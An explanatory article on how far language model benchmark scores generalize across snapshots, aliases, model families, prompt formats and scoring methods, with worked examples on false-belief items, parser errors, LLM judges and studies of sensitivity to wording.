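# Do benchmark results on AI language models hold for other model versions and other prompts?

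## What does a single benchmark score measure, and what is it taken to show?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give an AI model to measure how well it does some kind of work. Benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cover subjects such as school science, programming and medicine, and include many tests that psychologists first wrote for people. The score is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Companies use these scores to choose models, and researchers cite them as evidence of what language models can do.

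A benchmark score measures how one version of one model answered one set of questions, asked in one particular way, on a single occasion. Readers usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of benchmarks, argues that a high score means little without some reason to think it predicts performance on related tasks outside the test. But according to the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers tend to report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, for example by presenting a good score on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability to reason mathematically.

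### Running a benchmark

Each question in a benchmark is called an item. In one item, Anna puts her keys in the drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to the shelf while she is away. The question is where Anna will look for them first. The answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know Ben moved them. Psychologists use false-belief tasks like this one to test whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists the Sally-Anne and Smarties tests as the standard versions.

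A researcher puts the item to a model by wrapping it in a prompt, the whole text the model receives. The prompt might add "A: the drawer, B: the shelf" and an instruction to reply with one letter. The separators, option labels, option order and answer instruction make up the prompt format, which is distinct from the item's content. The model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token chosen from a list of probabilities for what comes next. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects each choice. At zero, the system always takes the most probable token. A scoring rule then marks each reply right or wrong, and the score is the average of these marks.

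Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, write this chain as a nested function:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the dataset, P the prompt specification, I the procedure by which the model m generates its replies, E the extraction and scoring of answers, and A the aggregation into a final figure. The model is only one of the inputs. The evaluation setup is everything around the model during the test: sampling settings, scoring method, tools, the amount of reasoning allowed, and any system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text).

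An error in the test setup can ruin a model's score. One benchmark in the audit allowed replies of at most five tokens, but the service that hosted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With the limit set to 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

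### Which model took the test?

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. The two can't always be told apart by name. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 also has no date, but it refers to a snapshot because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two versions. Google Cloud offers aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. OpenAI has an alias called chat-latest, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records new snapshots for it in June, August and October 2026.

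A model family is a group of models that one developer releases under a shared name but that differ in size, date or training. The GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI released in July 2026, consists of Sol, Terra and Luna, and the name gpt-5.6 alone is an alias for Sol. So "GPT-5.6 scored 75%" might refer to all three models, to whichever model the alias pointed to that week, or to Sol alone. Only the last reading is likely to match what somebody measured.

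Even a snapshot is only part of the system that produces the answers. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights (the numbers that training produced) fixed, but warns that changes in the surrounding infrastructure, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also lists hidden system prompts, filters and web search as components that may stand between a user and the language model itself.

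### Two ways to score a multiple-choice item

Marking free answers is hard because a correct answer can take many forms. For example, "the drawer" and "where she left them" can both be correct answers to the same question. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop a popular program for running benchmarks, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They point out that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple choice avoids this problem by restricting the possible answers, but the evaluator still has to find out which option the model chose. There are two common ways to do this.

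One is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options. The evaluator feeds in the prompt followed by an option, reads off the probability of each token in that option given everything before it, and adds up the logarithms:

log P(option | prompt) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest total log probability counts as the model's answer, although the model has written nothing. Every extra token lowers the total, which favours short options. If each token had a probability of one half, a three-token option would have a probability of 0.125 and a six-token option about 0.016. Evaluators therefore often divide the total by the option's length, or subtract the option's log probability without the question.

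The text scored as an "option" also varies. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cloze from lettered layouts. In a cloze layout, the prompt omits the alternatives, and the evaluator scores each full answer as a continuation of the question. In a lettered layout, the prompt lists the alternatives, and the evaluator scores only the letters. In a hybrid layout, the prompt lists the alternatives without letters, and the evaluator scores the full answers.

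The other way is to let the model write a reply and score that. A program may require an exact match or search the text for a pattern such as "(A)", or a second language model, called an LLM judge, may decide whether the reply is correct. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that researchers could not interpret their free replies and ranked the options by probability instead. Ranking by probability is still the more common method for models early in training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), while evaluators usually score finished products on their written replies. This is the only option for some products, such as GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not give its users any log probabilities.

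The two methods can give very different results. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, actually wrote. On one benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probability and 45.7% by generated answer, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Gemma-4 is therefore 27 points ahead or 40 points behind, depending on the scoring method. The methods measure different things about the same model, so neither is simply the wrong one.

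### Cognitive-style benchmarks

A cognitive-style benchmark uses a test adapted from experimental psychology to attribute a mental ability or bias to a model. *CogBench* (2024) took ten measures from seven experiments on learning and decision-making. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned 13 psychological tests into text and ran them on 54 models. In one item from a working-memory test, the letters G, V and g appear in turn, and the right response to the last is MATCH because it repeats the letter two places back.

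Such a score is taken to show more than a score on chemistry questions. Researchers ask a model to match letters, or to say where Anna will look, to study working memory and the understanding of other minds, and it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about these abilities from the answers. In the letter test, both models and people said MATCH more often to lures, letters that invite a false match, than to ordinary non-matching letters. But the models also said MATCH to 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people, a difference that a study reporting only the human-like effect would have missed.

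Ivanova (2023) gives a similar example in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences like this one: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." Its designers meant it to require knowledge of the world. By 2020 language models exceeded 90% on it, but researchers later found that models beat chance even with the trophy and the suitcase removed from the sentence, so part of their accuracy came from word associations.

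### What 30 out of 40 might be used to claim

Suppose one snapshot of a model answers 30 of 40 false-belief items (75%) correctly under one prompt. Each item has two options, so guessing would get about 20 right, and 30 is halfway between that and a perfect score. People might use this result to support any of the following claims.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The snapshot got 30 of these 40 items right, in this setup | The answer key is correct and the scoring rule read the replies correctly |
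| It would get about 75% of similar items right | The 40 items are a fair and large enough sample of such items, and the model did not meet them in training |
| It would do so under other wordings and formats | The answers depend on the content of the items and hardly at all on how the prompt presents it |
| The model will do the same next month | The name still leads to the same snapshot, and nothing that matters has changed around it |
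| Its successor will do at least as well | New training has kept or improved whatever produced the right answers |
| The whole family performs like this | Differences in size, date and training within the family matter little for this task |
| Language models in general perform like this | The family is representative of models from other developers |

The order is convenient but not strict. Someone could show that the successor does equally well under the original prompt without knowing how it does under other prompts.

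Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in general terms in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a measurement supports a wider inference only together with assumptions, and that a wider inference needs stronger ones. To infer performance on similar items from a benchmark score, they require that the test data be independent of the model, that the items be independent draws from one population, and that there be enough of them. Forty items is a small sample and leaves an uncertainty of several points either way. Their main example is the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same, so a claim that one model beats another may hold more widely than either model's score.

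Some informal evidence suggests that benchmark results hold for other prompt wordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) mentions that rephrasing the prompt changed no answers in a test with a fixed answer format, though the study did not vary the prompts systematically.

People disagree more about the claim about next month. Michaelov and colleagues hold that results on closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, apply reliably only to the particular runs of the versions tested. That is probably too strict for a snapshot whose provider promises fixed weights, but it is about right for an alias. Providers also retire old snapshots, after which nobody can repeat the test.

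Ivanova warns that results for one model may not hold for others and says authors should qualify their broader conclusions accordingly. A single success is enough, however, to support the claim that some language model can answer most of a benchmark's items. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for such existence proofs. One model's success doesn't show that language models in general can do the same.

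The claim that the model understands other minds goes beyond those in the table, because it requires an inference from the test items to the ability behind them. Psychologists discuss this inference in terms of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. One way to check is to compare results across tests of the same ability. In the coding data of *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, 160 entries record such a comparison and 294 record none.

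### A new format, a paraphrase and an altered item

Researchers often test how far a result generalizes by making small changes to the items and running them again. These changes are of three kinds, which the item about Anna can illustrate.

A new format changes an item's layout but not its wording. The options might be numbered 1 and 2 instead of lettered, or the shelf might come before the drawer. If the score falls, the cause may be the model, which perhaps favours whichever option comes first, or it may be the scoring. Berriche and colleagues describe a model that replied to multiple-choice questions with explanations in prose, and the scoring program took the first option letter it found as the model's answer. Reading the raw replies shows whether the model or the scoring caused the drop.

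A paraphrase rewords the item but keeps its meaning and correct answer, as in "Anna left her keys in the drawer. Ben put them on the shelf after she had gone." A model that solves the original but fails the paraphrase depends on particular phrases, perhaps because the original was in its training data. Such a failure is evidence against the claim that the result holds for other wordings, and it also casts some doubt on the original success.

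An altered item changes the facts and often the correct answer. If Anna watches through the window as Ben moves the keys from the drawer to the shelf, she will look on the shelf. A model that still answers "the drawer" has followed a familiar pattern and ignored the story, which is evidence about the ability itself. The Winograd items come in pairs for this reason. Replacing "too small" with "too large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. But an altered item is a new question that may be harder or less clear than the original, so it needs to be tested on people separately. Ivanova asks for this whenever nobody has yet tested the exact wording on people.

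Confusing changes to a question's content with changes to its wording or format leads to wrong conclusions. A drop in score on altered items is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the altered question may well have a different right answer. Similarly, stable scores across ten formats do not show that a model uses the facts of the story.

### Capability and behaviour

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do under at least one prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does under a given prompt. They were responding to a study that many readers took as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated. They found no evidence that it had lost capability. Its behaviour had changed on certain prompts, but slightly different prompts were enough to bring the capability out.

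A benchmark records a model's behaviour. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) describes its scores as observed performance, not underlying competence. Correct and wrong answers therefore support different conclusions about what the model can do. The 30 correct answers suggest that it can solve items of this kind, provided that guessing, memory and word association have been ruled out. The ten wrong answers show only that it did not solve those items with this prompt, and it might solve some of them with another.

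Whether behaviour or capability matters depends on who is using the score. A company whose customers will type questions in their own words needs to know how the model behaves across the full range of those questions. Someone who wants to rule out that a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know what the model is capable of, and a low score under one prompt is weak evidence that it couldn't help.

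## How much does the prompt format change a score, and is the cause the model or the scoring?

A different layout might turn some of those ten wrong answers into right ones, and some of the 30 right answers into wrong ones. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how large such changes could be in the models of that time. The largest difference it reported for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 percentage points of accuracy between prompts with the same meaning. Other researchers have since argued that most of the effect comes from the way evaluators score the replies. Both the model and the scoring contribute, and how much each contributes depends on the model and the scoring program.

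### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread. It describes a prompt format as a series of small choices: which separator follows a field name such as "Passage" (a colon, a dash, a line break), what stands between the fields, whether the names are in capitals, and whether the options carry letters, numbers or Roman numerals. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields with the same names and differ only in these choices. For the item about Anna, "Question: ... Answer: ..." and "QUESTION - ... ANSWER - ..." would be equivalent.

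The spread is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst:

spread = max accuracy(f) − min accuracy(f), taken over all formats f

Trying 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 replies for a single task. FormatSpread avoids most of this work with Thompson sampling. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over that format's true accuracy, which is wide at first and narrows as results come in. In each round it draws one number at random from every distribution, tries the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Soon, formats that look poor get few questions. Half of the replies go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 51,200 replies, it came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the questions equally among the formats came within four.

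The researchers used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats, but on a quarter of the tasks the spread was at least 14.8 points, and the largest was 56.2. LLaMA-2-70B, a larger model from the same family as the one with the 76-point spread, had a median of 17.1 points, but the researchers scored it with a different method, so the two medians aren't strictly comparable.

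Most small format changes affected accuracy much less than the extremes the search found. Changing one feature, such as a separator, moved accuracy by five points or more in 11% of cases when the researchers ranked the options by probability. The figure was 24% when they used prefix matching, which checks whether the written reply begins with the correct answer.

### Why the same prompt can be unfair to one model

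Researchers who compare two models usually give both the same prompt, which looks fair. It would be fair if a format helped or hurt every model equally. Suppose the score of model m in format f has three parts:

S(m, f) = a(m) + b(f) + c(m, f)

Here a is the model's average over all formats, b is the amount by which a format raises or lowers every model's score, and c is how well the format happens to suit that particular model. The difference between two models in the same format is then

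S(m₁, f) − S(m₂, f) = a(m₁) − a(m₂) + c(m₁, f) − c(m₂, f)

The shared effect b cancels out but c remains, so if c is large, a comparison in one format partly measures which model the format suits.

Sclar and colleagues took pairs of prompt formats in which one did worse than the other for one model, and checked whether the same was true for a second model. It was true in 56% to 61% of cases, depending on the models, while chance would give 50%. This suggests that a format's effect depends heavily on the model, so knowing that a format worked well for one model told them little about whether it would work well for another.

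Changing the format could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in another format. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Asking more questions in one format would not have revealed the reversal, because each result was a sound measurement of performance in that format.

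### Correct answers marked wrong

Which format scores higher can also depend on the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues give an example from a task where the model sorted short passages by the kind of stereotype they contained. When they scored answers by ranking the options' probabilities, accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. When they used prefix matching, the order reversed, and accuracy was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without.

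With prefix matching, low scores often coincided with replies that matched none of the options. Some of these replies are nonsense, and others are correct answers in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise.

Suppose the program looks for the exact form "The answer is A." and the model, when asked where Anna will look for her keys, replies "The answer is (A)." The letter is right, but the parser, the part of the program that extracts answers, finds no match because of the brackets. The program then applies a fallback rule, such as marking the reply wrong or choosing an option at random.

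Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, found this fault in the official scoring program of ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions. The program could not read 507 of the replies from Llama-3.2-11B, 460 of which had the brackets. It assigned a random option to each unreadable reply. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both spellings and marked the remaining unreadable replies wrong, the model's score on the same replies rose from 44.8% to 74.3%.

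Scoring programs can also give credit for answers that a model never gave. MMAD, a benchmark on faults in industrial parts, uses a program that matches an unreadable reply to the option with the closest spelling. When asked whether a part was defective, one model replied "The object is a nail," which the program matched to "Yes" and marked correct. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% on all 1,670 questions under this rule, but 52.2% when every unreadable reply was marked wrong. Human readers found a definite answer in only 23% of 110 unreadable replies from two models, yet the program had marked 72% of the 110 correct. The stricter rule also made errors, because 17% of these replies stated the correct answer in words. Three other models always answered with a readable option letter, and their scores were the same under both rules.

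The scoring method can also change the results of models that reason before they answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking always gave a readable answer on MMAD, but it repeated the list of options while reasoning. Some of the benchmark's scoring programs take the first option letter they find, and others take the last. The same replies scored 68.9% with the first letter and 78.4% with the last.

The score also depends on whether the total includes unreadable replies. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 produced two readable replies out of 1,000 on one benchmark, and both were correct. Its score is 100% if the program counts only readable replies and 0.2% if it counts all replies.

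These errors affect some models and benchmarks more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching parser failed on 0.1% of replies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on 25.2% of its replies on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, the parser failed on only 3.6% of replies from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3. Such gaps can change which model scores higher. In the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU when graded by pattern matching, but lower when graded by an LLM judge or by humans.

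Whether a reply that the scoring program can't read counts as a model's failure depends on what the score is meant to show. An older version of a public leaderboard required models to finish their mathematics answers with a set sentence that ended "I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* explains that some models introduced their answers differently, and the leaderboard marked correct answers wrong. If the score is meant to measure mathematical ability, those marks are scoring errors. But a company whose software has to read the replies automatically would be right to count them as failures. If the score is meant to show whether a model holds false beliefs, it is hard to see why the closing sentence should matter.

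### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. It tests seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that vary the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for a reply, but not the questions. Four of the models are open, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the other three are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

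They scored the results first with conventional methods and then with an LLM judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the reply.

On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2 under conventional scoring ran from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28, or 28 points. With the judge the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a point. The ranking of models also became steadier. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

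ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The average ρ among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. With four models, swapping two with adjacent ranks lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, so the average would be 0.92 if 40% of the comparisons had one such swap and the rest had none.

This is strong evidence that conventional scoring can exaggerate prompt sensitivity, but parser errors can't explain the result on ARC-Challenge, because the conventional method for multiple-choice questions compared option probabilities and used no parser. Some of the templates asked for a whole sentence, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". The most probable next word after such a prompt is likely to be "I", and the probabilities of the answer letters at that point may have little to do with the letter the model would eventually write. The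 option probabilities varied while the written answers stayed steady, so the result is mainly another reason to distrust option probabilities.

Benchmarks with free answers test the parser more directly. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the conventional score counts the words that the reply shares with the correct answer. If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so precision, recall and their combined score, F1, are all one half, although the answer is right. Replacing this score with the judge raised the average rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the conventional program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equal. There the two methods gave almost the same correlation, 0.959 and 0.965, so a well-built parser can evidently be as steady as a judge.

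Hua and colleagues also tested two older models to see whether the stability was new. When a judge scored the replies, the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 for an early version of Mistral-7B. So even some models of the generation that Sclar and colleagues studied could be fairly steady across templates when a judge read their replies. However, the two studies did not use the same tasks or formats, and Sclar and colleagues used FormatSpread to search for the worst cases, while Hua and colleagues used 12 templates that were not chosen for the results they gave.

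### The same average with different answers

A model can keep the same score while its answers change. Suppose it correctly answers items 1 to 30 of the 40 false-belief items with one template and items 11 to 40 with another. Both scores are 75%, but the model gets half of the items right with only one of the two templates.

Hua and colleagues collected the data to check for this by having three people judge whether one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark were correct under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, Gemma-2's answers to 48% of the questions were correct under some templates and wrong under others.

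| Benchmark | Rank agreement, option probabilities | Rank agreement, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

*Rank agreement is among the four open models. The last column is for Gemma-2, as judged by people.*

The 52% is a strict measure, because one odd result out of 12 counts against a question. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, which was 0.67 on GPQA Diamond. This implies that switching between two randomly chosen templates changed at most about 17% of results on average. People judged the answers directly, so neither a rigid parser nor an LLM judge can have caused the changes.

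Difficulty probably explains much of the pattern. A small model has to guess at many graduate-level questions, and a slight change in the prompt can change its guess. The ranking of the four open models also varied more on GPQA Diamond than on the easier benchmarks, even when the judge scored the answers. The conclusion that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artifact of scoring therefore holds better for average scores on questions that are easy for the model than for single answers to hard ones.

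A researcher may want to use a cognitive-style benchmark to show that a model passes stories about moved objects but fails stories about mislabelled containers. That claim depends on which items the model gets right, so a stable total score does not support it.

### Separating accuracy from readability

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gave four models the same questions from seven benchmarks in five formats: a plain one, two with labelled fields, one that asked for reasoning first, and one that required JSON, a strict notation that software can read. The models produced 140,000 replies. For each model and benchmark, Mehta separately calculated how widely accuracy and parseability ranged across the five formats. The range of accuracy is the Format Sensitivity Index, and parseability is the share of replies from which the scoring program could extract an answer.

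Unreadable replies counted as wrong, so the two are linked by a simple identity:

accuracy = parseability × accuracy among readable replies

A score can fall because either factor falls, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy doesn't show which.

| Model | Accuracy range (points) | Parseability range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
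| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

*Averages over seven benchmarks.*

Phi-4 had an accuracy of 0.7% in the JSON format, where only 2.8% of its replies were readable. Despite an instruction in the prompt not to use markdown, a notation for formatting text, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with the markdown symbols that mark a block of code. Its score therefore doesn't show how many of the questions it could answer. Qwen-2.5-72B followed all five formats, and its highest and lowest accuracy differed by only 2.4 points. Some of that difference may be chance, because five scores are almost never exactly equal.

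The study's setup probably made parseability look more important than it usually is. Replies were limited to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for code symbols or reasoning before an answer. Since accuracy cannot exceed parseability under this scoring rule, the strong correlation between them (0.825) is partly a result of the rule itself. But Mehta reports that some formats raised accuracy even where nearly all the replies were parseable, so parseability was not the only cause.

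### Thousands of versions of each question

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on a much larger scale. They took 7,800 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and varied five features of the prompt: the option labels (six kinds), the separator (seven), the order of the options (six), the wording of the instruction (13), and whether the prompt included worked examples. This gives 6,552 versions of each question. The published dataset holds more than 250 million model outputs.

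Five small open models were all sensitive to changes in the prompt. OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Changing the wording of the instruction shifted Mistral's accuracy by eight points, averaged over all the other prompt features. The best format also differed between models, as Sclar and colleagues found too. Greek letters were the best option labels for OLMo but ranked third for Mistral. Adding worked examples reduced the variation, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points on every benchmark for which Habba and colleagues plotted the comparison.

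The scoring program, which was neither a rigid parser nor an LLM judge, compared the meaning of each reply with that of each option and chose the closest option, so stray brackets should not have made a correct answer count as wrong. This is some evidence that scores remain sensitive to prompt format even when the scoring is more flexible. But a program that always picks the closest option may also assign an answer to a reply that contains none, as the MMAD program did with the nail.

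The range from 1% to 99% may come largely from a preference for certain answer positions. One of the orders always put the correct answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100% on it, whatever the questions were. The same model would score 0% on an order that always put the correct answer somewhere else. Each of these scores also rests on only 100 questions. A preference for certain positions is a real fault in the model, but it is different from sensitivity to punctuation.

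Habba and colleagues found some questions that a model answered correctly in every version and some that it always got wrong. Results on those questions are much more likely to hold in other formats than results on questions it got right only in some versions.

### How far can an LLM judge be trusted?

A language model judge can treat "(A)", "A" and "the drawer" as the same answer, which solves most of the problems with parsers. In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge's decisions closely matched those of human graders. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92 over all six benchmarks. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the human graders' agreement with one another was about as low there. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge made almost no difference.

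But a judge has a prompt of its own. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, took up the question that Hua and colleagues had left open: how much do a judge's verdicts change when its own instructions change? They gave 25 judges pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Judges sometimes contradict themselves even when the instruction stays the same, so the researchers also repeated each instruction unchanged and subtracted this baseline:

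change due to wording = agreement across two wordings − agreement across two identical runs

Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 18.1 points when the judges rated the coherence of summaries on a scale from one to five, and by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges answered ten questions under two equivalent prompts. One judge preferred the same response under both prompts on seven questions and the other on eight, but ten questions are too few to provide more than weak evidence.

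These results don't refute Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given the correct answer. Checking whether "Fifty years" means "50 years" is much easier than deciding how coherent a summary is, and the judges in *JudgeSense* had no correct answers to compare with. An LLM judge is probably safe for items with short, definite answers, such as where Anna will look, but it is riskier for items that ask a model to explain why she will look there, because the judge has to assess the quality of the explanation.

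Judges may also affect what a benchmark measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two reasoning tests should produce more similar rankings than a reasoning test and a refusal test, which measures whether models decline harmful requests.

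Desai and colleagues compared the influence of subject and scoring on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They used a regression to predict how strongly the rankings from each pair of benchmarks correlated, based on whether the two tested the same concept and whether they had the same score format. When the researchers divided the formats into LLM judge and everything else, sharing a format predicted similar rankings (coefficient 0.526), but sharing a concept did not (−0.058). The contrast was weaker when they also separated multiple-choice questions from free answers scored by exact match. The coefficients were then 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, both statistically significant.

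The rankings from SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, resembled those from other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those from the refusal benchmarks that used a judge.

The judges may not be the cause. Benchmarks that use them also ask for free replies, and writing a good reply may take skills that choosing a letter doesn't. The regression can't separate a bias shared by the judges from a skill shared by the tasks. Either way, agreement between two benchmarks is weaker evidence of a common ability when both use an LLM judge. Good scores on two false-belief benchmarks, one with a judge and one with multiple-choice questions, would support a claim about false beliefs better than good scores on two benchmarks that both use judges.

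## Does sensitivity to wording fade as models improve?

Many of the models in these experiments were small, and some are now several years old. If better models are less sensitive to wording, a score from one wording should predict scores from other wordings more reliably as models improve. Two groups of researchers, both with members at IBM, published results in 2026 that seem to contradict each other on whether this sensitivity is fading.

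Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model answers consistently once it has mastered a task, and that researchers could therefore spend less effort measuring consistency. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Wording Effect* that sensitivity to wording doesn't fade, and that the models with the best scores depend most on the wording they happened to get. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two groups counted.

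### How the two groups tested it

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest dataset was IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA. They asked each question in 24 configurations, which combined two versions of the prompt template, two or four worked examples, three levels of noise (such as tabs in place of spaces) and two temperatures. A question counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times.

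In a linear fit, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the 54 combinations of model and dataset. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently.

Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). One language model rewrote every question in many ways, such as a politer request, a scene for an artist or a farmer, or a list of variables in the style of a program. A second model discarded versions whose correct answer had changed, and a third judged the tested models' answers. An average of about 20 rewordings per question remained, although another part of the paper reports about 13. More remained for MMLU questions than for mathematics questions.

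They then compared three scores: accuracy on the original wording (the reported score), the share of questions the model got right under at least one wording (the best case), and the share it got right under every wording (the worst case). The average gap between best and worst was 74.7 points. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a reported score of 93.4% on GSM8K, a best case of 99.2% and a worst case of 38.2%.

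### What a worst-case score measures

Phi-4's worst-case score of 38.2% is the share of questions it answered correctly in every version, not its accuracy under any single wording. Adding versions can therefore lower the score but never raise it.

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly under each of n wordings, and its errors are independent of one another. Then

worst case = pⁿ  and  best case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

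With p = 0.93 and 21 wordings (the original and 20 others), the worst case is about 22% and the best case is almost 100%. The gap is 78 points, although the model's expected accuracy is 93% under every wording. If the model instead always failed the same 7% of questions and always answered the rest correctly, its accuracy would still be 93% under every wording, but there would be no gap.

| Number of wordings | Worst case if errors are independent | Worst case if the same questions always fail |
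|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 6 | 65% | 93% |
| 14 | 36% | 93% |
| 21 | 22% | 93% |

If each GSM8K question had about 13 rewordings, Phi-4's worst-case accuracy of 38% is close to what independent errors would give at an average accuracy of 93%. This doesn't prove that its average stayed at 93%. Thakur and colleagues don't report accuracy averaged over all the rewordings, and some of their results suggest that it fell. Writing the question in the style of a program made 41.2% of correct answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers right. Those rates would lower the study's average accuracy of 59% to about 44%. Changing the whitespace made only 11.7% of correct answers wrong.

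Another of their results is easier to interpret. Across all the rewordings, 67.2% of questions switched between right and wrong at least once. Of those questions, 30% switched with a single rewording chosen at random, 74% with five and 93% with ten. One rewording therefore changed the result on about 20% of all questions. That figure is a better guide to what happens when somebody rewords a question than the 74.7-point gap is.

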